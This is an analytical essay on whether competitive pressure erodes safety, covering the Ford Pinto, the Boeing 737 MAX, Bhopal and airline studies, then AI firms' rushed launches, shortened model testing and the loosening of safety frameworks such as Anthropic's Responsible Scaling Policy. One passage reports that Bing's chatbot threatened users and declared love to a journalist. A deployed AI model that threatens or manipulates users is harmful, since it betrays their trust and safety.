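In the 1960s more and more Americans were buying imported cars, and Ford wanted to produce a small car quickly. It planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, though a new model usually took about three and a half years. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the project, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000.

The most detailed official account of the Pinto's design is the California Court of Appeal's ruling in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), which concerned a crash in May 1972. A six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. The appeal judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence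 in favour of the plaintiffs, who had won at trial, so their account gives the strongest version of the case against Ford.

Carmakers normally do preliminary engineering studies before they style a car, but Ford was in a hurry and styled the Pinto first. Because of the styling, the engineers had to put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, although European and Japanese makers preferred to put it above the axle in small cars. This left only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash, far less than in any other American car. Exposed bolts near the axle could also pierce the tank. When Ford crashed test cars at 21 miles per hour, their tanks tore and leaked.

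Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour for $15.30 a car, less than 1% of the target price. The tank would then probably have been safe in the crash that killed Gray. Putting it above the axle would have cost less than $10 and made it safe at 50 miles per hour or more, but that placement didn't fit the car's styling.

The executives who approved production knew the test results. Harley Copp, who had been in charge of Ford's crash tests, testified that they went ahead to save money, and other evidence supported him. In April 1971, about seven months after the Pinto went on sale, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal repairs. Ford built Gray's car six months later. The rush to market can explain the tank's bad position, but not Ford's decision to leave it unprotected once the car was selling, which was about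 cost. Competition still played a part, because Ford set its price limit with cheap imports in mind, but a company that merely wanted more profit per car could have made the same choice.

In many retellings, the main evidence is an internal memo in which Ford supposedly weighed the lives of Pinto drivers against the price of a repair. The memo is real, but it is about something else. Two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby, wrote it in 1973 in response to a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks from vehicles that roll over. They considered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole American industry. At $11 per vehicle, compliance would cost about $137 million. The benefits came to about $50 million:

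- 180 deaths avoided, at $200,000 each
- 180 serious burn injuries avoided, at $67,000 each
- 2,100 burned vehicles avoided, at $700 each

The $200,000 figure came from the regulator. According to *1978*, a textbook chapter on the Pinto recall, carmakers and the regulator had informally agreed in 1966 that companies could use cost-benefit analysis in safety decisions. The report discussed at the April 1971 meeting is better evidence against Ford, because it covered the safety of fuel tanks in collisions and the savings from delay.

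The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that sum, finding that Ford had shown a "conscious and callous disregard of public safety". The judges also noted that Ford had little to fear from regulators. Federal penalties for breaking car safety standards were capped at $800,000 for a related series of offences, whereas spending $15.30 on each of the 1.5 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million. With penalties that low, even a company without rivals would have had little reason to spend the money.

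Prosecutors in Indiana later charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in another Pinto. The law professor Richard Epstein recounts that Ford was publicly accused of undue haste before the trial and got the case moved about fifty miles to escape local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

Ford recalled Pintos in 1978, after the federal road safety regulator linked their rear-end fires to 27 deaths. A year earlier, the journalist Mark Dowie had put the death toll at 500 or more. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued that much of the popular story was wrong. He said that people had misunderstood the memo and that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car. He did not fully clear the design, because the Pinto did worse than average in rear-end fires, which were rare. Almost twenty years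 later, a WardsAuto columnist repeated the popular story in an article about Toyota, then corrected himself after a Ford manager told him about Schwartz's work.

The Pinto's average death rate complicates the argument that competition erodes safety. If Ford's rushed car was about as dangerous as other small cars, either the rush did little harm overall or every maker of small cars was taking too little care. A race to the bottom would produce the second result, but death rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

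### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had planned to respond with an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In January 2011 the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that it was hard to find a good business case for putting new engines on the old 737.

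That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, and it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, the old 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this approach would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which can cause a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from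 the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

Boeing had told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Southwest had 200 of the aircraft on firm order in January 2017, so Boeing could have owed that customer alone $200 million.

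This gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and they warned in the minutes of their meeting that a "new function" could mean more certification work and training. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

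Several people at Boeing knew about parts of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act on the FAA's behalf knew of this test, but none reported it to the agency. Another employee with this authority asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. But the chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told investigators that he had not known about the test, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

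On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Mistakes outside Boeing contributed to the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty refurbished sensor the day before, and the crew of the previous flight had not recorded how they regained control.

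The FAA had several chances to prevent the crashes. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud.

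In their report on the 737 MAX, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure list the pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo first among five themes. Boeing used a countdown clock for major milestones and cut 2,000 hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Managers also rejected a computer-based speed indicator that could have checked the ordinary one, because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training. These findings are closer to the evidence that the corporate race argument needs than anything in the Pinto case, because they connect a rival's product to particular safety decisions.

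Further evidence in the same report suggests causes other than competition. Current and former employees said that Boeing began putting finance before engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, which left it with one fewer competitor. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. That would have covered developing four new aircraft at $10 billion each, so Boeing was short of time rather than money. Airbus faced the same competition and had also put new engines on an old design, yet its A320neo had no comparable crashes. Competition explains MCAS's reliance on one sensor especially poorly, because the aircraft already had a second.

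The shortcuts also lost Boeing money. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, more than twice the $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. In most formal models of a race, firms know the risk and accept it because they expect to lose more by being cautious. Boeing's managers seem to have misjudged the risk, and a tight schedule makes such mistakes more likely because it leaves less time to find them.

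### Bhopal

The plant at Bhopal belonged to Union Carbide India, which was just over half owned by the American company Union Carbide. The plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. The reaction heated the tank, and a cloud of gas spread over the surrounding neighbourhoods while people slept.

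The plant had several defences against such a leak, and none of them worked that night. Managers had shut down the refrigeration system that was supposed to keep the tank cool. A scrubber for neutralizing escaping gas was on standby and too small for a release of this size. The flare tower, which should have burned the gas off, was out of service because workers had removed a section of corroded pipe. The company had also cut the crew of the methyl isocyanate unit by about half.

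Union Carbide had reason to know that the plant was dangerous, because its own engineers from the United States had inspected it in 1982 and warned that toxic material could escape. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the company neglected maintenance and training as profits fell.

Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The state government counted 3,787 deaths. Edward Broughton's 2005 public health review, *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, gives estimates of as many as 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The early count was uncertain because survivors buried or cremated many bodies in haste, and many victims lived in informal settlements with poor records. The later deaths are even harder to count because doctors often cannot tell whether the gas caused a lung disease that kills someone ten years later.

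Union Carbide blamed sabotage. In 1988, Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose directly to the tank. The main rival explanation was that workers had washed out nearby pipes without first inserting a metal plate to block the flow, and that the water ran through leaking valves into the tank. Kalelkar replied that the water would have had to travel too far, and that investigators later found some of those pipes dry. His critics pointed out that Union Carbide, whose liability was in question, had paid for his investigation.

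The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because a plant that stores such a chemical should be able to survive water getting in, whether deliberately or by accident. Even if sabotage started the reaction, it would not explain why the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare all failed to contain it. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989 to settle the civil claims. In 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former managers and executives of the Indian company of causing death by negligence.

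The Bhopal disaster's connection with competition is weak. Broughton attributes the plant's poor sales largely to crop failures and debt, which left Indian farmers with less money for pesticides. In 1984 Union Carbide India was trying to sell the plant, and when it found no buyer it planned to dismantle parts of it and ship them abroad. Earlier, according to Broughton, competition in the chemical industry had pushed the company to make its own ingredients on the site, which was more dangerous than mixing finished chemicals. But by 1984 the plant was not trying to beat anyone to market, and a monopolist whose customers had run out of money would have had the same reason to save on maintenance.

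### If the rivals had held back

One way to judge how much competition contributed to a disaster is to ask what would have happened if the firm's rivals had agreed to hold back.

If Airbus had delayed the A320neo for several years, Boeing would probably have kept to its plan for a new aircraft, and the 737 MAX would not have existed in the form that crashed. A new aircraft might have had faults of its own, as did Boeing's 787, a completely new design that regulators around the world grounded in January 2013 after two battery fires. But the engineers would have had more time, and Boeing would have had less reason to disguise new software as old.

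In the Pinto case, a proposed federal standard would have required every new car to survive a crash at 20 miles per hour without significant fuel leakage. A company that neglects safety only because its rivals do should welcome such a rule, since it removes the disadvantage of being careful. Ford's managers instead discussed how much they could save by putting off the repairs. One reason may be that the rule would have burdened some companies more than others. A Ford report from 1970 identified the Pinto as the model that would be hardest to bring into compliance, while foreign makers already tended to put the tank above the axle.

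Restraint by rivals would have made little difference at Bhopal. It might have raised pesticide prices slightly, but it would not have restored the farmers' incomes. The plant needed either money for maintenance or an orderly closure.

Boeing was under time pressure, Union Carbide India was under cost pressure, and Ford was under both. Time pressure is strongest before release, when a company decides which tests to skip. Cost pressure lasts as long as a product or plant loses money, and it gradually weakens existing safeguards. An AI company might face time pressure when a rival is about to launch a better model, and cost pressure when it has to cut the staff who monitor a model already in use. An agreement among rivals to slow down would ease the time pressure but could make the cost pressure worse, because a company that sells less has less to spend on safety.

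### Why three disasters cannot settle the question

Even if competition had been the main cause of all three disasters, they would not show that competition generally makes products less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases that had both a disaster and a story about competitive pressure. To learn whether competition raises the risk, researchers would also need to count the firms that faced strong competition and had no disaster, then compare the disaster rate with that of firms that faced little competition.

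An invented example shows how misleading the disasters alone can be:

| | Products | Disasters | Disasters per 100 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 900 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Weak competition | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, products with strong competitors were only a third as likely to end in disaster as other products. They still accounted for three quarters of the disasters because most products in the example have strong competitors, as most products in market economies do. Someone who looked only at disasters would wrongly conclude that competition makes them more likely.

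Hindsight adds to the problem. After a crash, investigators read hundreds of thousands of pages of company records, and in any large project they will find deadlines, budget cuts and worried engineers. Nobody searches this way when a product turns out well. Airbus presumably had schedules and cost targets for the A320neo too, but that plane has had no equivalent of the 18-month congressional investigation into the 737 MAX.

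The 737 MAX shows that a rival's launch can influence safety decisions even in a strictly regulated industry with a strong interest in its reputation. The case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the same rivalry also leads companies to make improvements that prevent other accidents.

### Profits, competition and accidents at airlines

Airlines are useful for finding a general pattern because their accidents are recorded and there are many companies to compare. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied how the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines varied with their profits and other aspects of their financial health between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines.

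This supports the cost-pressure explanation of Bhopal better than it supports a race, because bad management, expensive fuel or a recession can reduce profits just as competition can. Data on all scheduled American airlines from 1955 to 1986 also showed no sign that accident rates depended on the industry's overall profitability. If competition made flying dangerous by reducing every airline's profits, these data might be expected to show it, although yearly totals of rare events may vary too much to reveal a small effect.

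A later study found that accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, rather than at those in the deepest financial trouble. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and compared each airline's results with a target based on its recent performance. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its target.

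A plausible explanation is that small savings matter most to a company just short of a goal. An airline far above its target does not need them, and one far below cannot reach the target by trimming maintenance. Madsen doubted that managers deliberately traded safety for profit. His result does not directly contradict Rose's, because he compared each airline's profits with its own past profits, while she compared more and less profitable airlines. An airline that earns little every year could be close to its target every year, and so count as dangerous in both studies.

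Neither study measures competition itself, but the deregulation of American airlines was something like an experiment in it. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then removed most of these controls, new airlines entered the market, and airlines began to compete on price. Many people expected safety to suffer. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes a lawyer who said in 1990 that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety". Rose describes the theory behind such worries in a later review. When airlines could not compete on price, they competed on service, and the high safety standards of the period might have been part of that service.

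The accident record did not support this. American airlines' accident rates continued to fall after 1978, and the trend did not visibly worsen. Aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting were also improving, so the rates might have fallen even faster without deregulation. Lower fares probably also saved some lives by persuading people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous per mile.

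When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it freed fares and routes but kept the FAA's safety rules, and the lesson for AI depends on those rules. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance, and insurers generally don't base an airline's premium on its own safety record, so the market alone gives airlines a fairly weak incentive to exceed the rules. The experience after 1978 therefore suggests that safety can rise under strong price competition when a regulator sets a minimum, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under the same system decades later, after the FAA had handed much of its checking to the company.

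### What customers want

Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel measured competition more directly in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They studied New York State's mandatory vehicle emissions tests, which private garages carry out. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the harm from a polluting car falls mostly on other people, so a garage can please its customers by being illegally lenient. Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages, the researchers compared garages that had many competitors with those that had few.

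Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's car, which helps explain their leniency. New garages used leniency to win business from established ones. The study supports general conclusions far better than three disasters do, because it includes the garages that behaved well. But it was not an experiment, since garages choose where to open, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

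The mechanism resembles Boeing's promise to the airlines. The airlines wanted to avoid the expense of simulator training, and Boeing competed for their orders by making sure they could. In both cases, competition gave paying customers what they wanted, as it usually does, and other people bore much of the risk.

Competition can improve safety when customers want safety for themselves. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied a reform of the English health service. From 2006 patients could choose between hospitals, while the government fixed the price it paid for each treatment, so hospitals had to compete on quality. They compared hospitals that had nearby rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where competition was possible, and costs did not rise.

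Prices in the emissions market were also restricted, so the freedom to cut prices cannot explain why the two studies had different results. Patients and drivers wanted different things. Companies that buy AI systems resemble both groups, since they want accurate work for themselves but have little reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

### A race to publish first

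None of these studies concerns a race to be first, the kind of competition that matters most for the release of AI models. The closest evidence comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The first to deposit a structure receives most of the recognition. The database also contains standard measures of how accurately each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could judge quality without relying on opinion.

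Hill and Stein estimated how important each project had looked before anyone completed it. They reasoned that promising projects would attract more rivals, and that fear of losing would make each team stop work sooner. The data were consistent with this. More promising structures, for which accuracy was most valuable, attracted more competing teams, took less time to complete and were of lower quality.

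Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower quality without any race. They looked at structural genomics groups, which receive funding to work through large numbers of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the cause, quality should have fallen just as much for the most promising proteins in these groups. It fell less, which suggests that the race caused much of the decline among other researchers.

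This is the best support outside AI for the claim that rivalry over speed lowers care, and the effect does not depend on anyone being short of money. In a separate study of scientists who lost such races, Hill and Stein estimated that the losing paper still received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. A modest advantage for the winner was apparently enough to make people hurry, as it is in the duopoly model of early release.

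The effect could be larger or smaller for aircraft and AI models than for protein structures. No regulator checks a protein structure before publication, and a scientist who publishes a slightly inaccurate one does not face a lawsuit. An AI company has more to lose from a visible failure, but also far more to gain from being first. An inaccurate protein structure is also easier to correct, because another team can redo it with better data.

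## Safety decisions at AI companies under competition

According to the 2023 argument, careful AI companies will neglect safety because their rivals do. Testing this requires evidence that a company neglected safety and evidence of why. If the company names a rival as the reason in its own documents, that is strong evidence of competitive pressure. Employees' accounts are weaker evidence, and suggestive timing, such as a launch the day before a competitor's event, is weaker still.

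### Self-driving cars

Competition has already produced winners and losers in the driverless taxi market. In the late 2010s, Waymo (a sister company of Google), Uber and Cruise (owned mostly by General Motors) were all trying to launch driverless taxis in American cities.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had reduced the crew of each car from two people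 to one, and the operator of this car was looking at her phone.

The investigators blamed the crash on the operator's inattention and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing causes, but they did not name competition. Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving programme until 2017, had texted the company's chief executive that he saw self-driving as a race they needed to win. The message shows how he viewed competition, but not that this view affected the decisions about the braking or the crew, so competition is only an inferred cause of the crash.

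On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

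The evidence of rivalry is better for Cruise, because company insiders named the competitor. Mickle, Metz and Lu (2023), in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly*, reported that insiders blamed a culture of putting speed before safety and said Cruise's chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. However, these are employees' accounts after a disaster, when people have reasons to blame the boss.

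Waymo expanded more slowly and is the only one of the three still running driverless taxis. By early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week, and investors valued it at $126 billion. In its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, Waymo found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. In December 2025, however, it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

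### When poor safety costs a company its market

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to question whether AI companies must race to the bottom. Cruise and Uber had worse safety records than Waymo and lost to it. If carelessness can destroy a company's business, then the 2023 argument's claim that careful firms fall behind is wrong for at least some markets.

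The history supports their objection, but less clearly than it first appears. Uber sold its self-driving unit during the pandemic, when the company was losing money and the programme was expensive. General Motors said it left because of the cost of expansion and an increasingly competitive market. Argo AI, a competitor backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any comparable scandal. Safety helped Waymo, but so did continued funding from its parent company, Alphabet, which allowed it to be patient. Tesla has remained one of the world's most valuable carmakers, although American regulators linked its driver-assistance software to at least 13 fatal crashes.

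The comparison applies only partly to general-purpose models. After a crash, investigators know when and where it happened and which company's car was involved. If a model helps someone plan an attack, they may never learn which model it was or whether the attacker would have managed without it. Passengers also bear much of the risk of an unsafe taxi, whereas most victims of a misused model are not its customers.

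Cruise lost its business because a state agency took away its permits, not because riders stopped booking. No American agency licenses general-purpose AI models before release, so a developer whose model caused a similar accident would have no permit to lose. The robotaxi companies could also learn from accidents that hurt one person at a time. Waymo's advantage became visible over millions of miles, but companies and customers cannot learn this way about a disaster that happens once.

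### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example from the AI industry was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

Competition was a documented motive for the speed of this launch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event that "the race starts today". *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) describes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He reasoned that the first company to introduce a new kind of product tends to win in the long run (the first-mover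 advantage), and that the difference could be a matter of weeks.

The email doesn't show which tests, if any, Microsoft skipped because of it. But a former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, later disclosed that Microsoft had tried out a version of Bing with an early GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

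Google is a clearer example of a careful company that became less careful. It had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but largely kept it from the public, partly to protect the company's reputation. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's managers, who looked for ways to speed up reviews of new AI products. According to Grant and Weise, two employees who did these reviews tried to stop the release of the chatbot Bard in March 2023 because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it anyway, calling it an experiment.

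Neither company gained much from rushing. A year later, Google still handled about nine in ten of the world's searches. Investors did punish Alphabet when a Bard advertisement contained a false claim about a space telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Anyone could check that claim, and investors notice errors of that kind.

### Less time for testing at OpenAI

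OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, it compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that employees felt pressure to finish by a launch date that managers had already set, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A company spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

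OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Later in 2024, Deepa Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed insiders, that the deadline was set because executives wanted to get ahead of Google. It is less clear whether the deadline caused harm. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model's risk "medium" or below in every category, low enough for release under its own rules, and nobody has shown that longer testing would have stopped the release.

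In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that used to take months. Eight people familiar with the tests described the change, and some blamed pressure to release new models quickly and keep up with rivals. One tester of GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. When OpenAI released its o3 model that month, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said it had examined the model for only a relatively short time.

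Automation can explain part of the reduction in testing time. A machine can run in an hour a set of questions that used to take a team a week. Automation helps less with the open-ended search for behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about, which is what GPT-4's testers needed their two months for. A new model may also need less testing if it differs only slightly from one the company has already studied. Several accounts provide good evidence that testing times have shortened, but the claim that competition caused this rests on the same anonymous witnesses.

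### Clauses about competitors

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its own, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

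Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic had introduced a comparable exception in a footnote in October 2024. Under that exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without proper ones, because doing so would add little to the risk.

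These clauses, written by the companies themselves, are evidence of competition. They show that the developers expect to need more freedom if a rival is careless, though not that any developer has used that freedom. The reasoning is weaker when several companies adopt it, because each can argue that its own release adds little to an existing danger, while the total danger can grow with every release.

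### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, which makes it the hardest test of whether competition leads even careful companies to compromise on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, which specified the safeguards a model would need once it reached a certain level of danger. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

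The 2023 policy allowed for loosening this promise in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and the footnote of October 2024 widened the exception to other developers. Anthropic also made several smaller changes. In October 2024, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third safety level had to withstand, explaining that such people were not part of the relevant threats. It applied that level to a new model later the same month. Loosening the rule so soon before applying it looks like a concession to the schedule, but any link to competitors is an inference.

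Anthropic itself cited competition as the reason for removing the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

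Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, gave further reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the matter open, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
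- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Only some of this concerns competition. A monopolist would also struggle with ambiguous tests and with security that nobody knows how to build, but it could keep its promise by waiting and losing some revenue. A company with rivals expects them to build the model in the meantime, so the same technical difficulty becomes a reason to give up the promise. Anthropic is on record giving competition as its reason, and most cases lack that documentation. But this is the company's account of its own decision, and a developer that merely found the promise expensive would have every reason to give the same explanation.

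#### What remains of the commitment

An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic will still hold back. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic initially defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The first three rows below summarize the appendix, and the fourth shows the case it leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
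|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
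| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The corporate race argument is about the situation in the fourth row. In the first row, Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety and to stop when the lead runs out, much as the leading team does in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the second, it cooperates as in a stag hunt, but it may struggle to be sure of the others, because it requires "strong evidence" about all of its competitors and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

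The policy makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If the company judges that the industry's risks are high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that others already pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to press for regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve.

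Anthropic revised the text four times by July. Since version 3.1, in April, it has said explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances too, a change it described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but outsiders cannot check whether it has considered a pause. Version 3.2 made a more substantial change by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, however, Anthropic narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

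In the July version, Anthropic also clarifies that it would not consider the threshold for a highly capable model crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing. This is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means the commitments in the appendix could take effect later than a reader of the first version might have expected.

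#### Critics and defenders

Billy Perrigo first reported the change in *Time*, under the headline *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told him that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

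Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had helped develop the idea of such policies, defended the revision. In his view, a hard promise to pause can distort a company's judgement, since staff who know that one finding would halt the business have a reason not to reach it. Anthropic noted in the announcement that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy. That would have been worse than dropping the promise openly.

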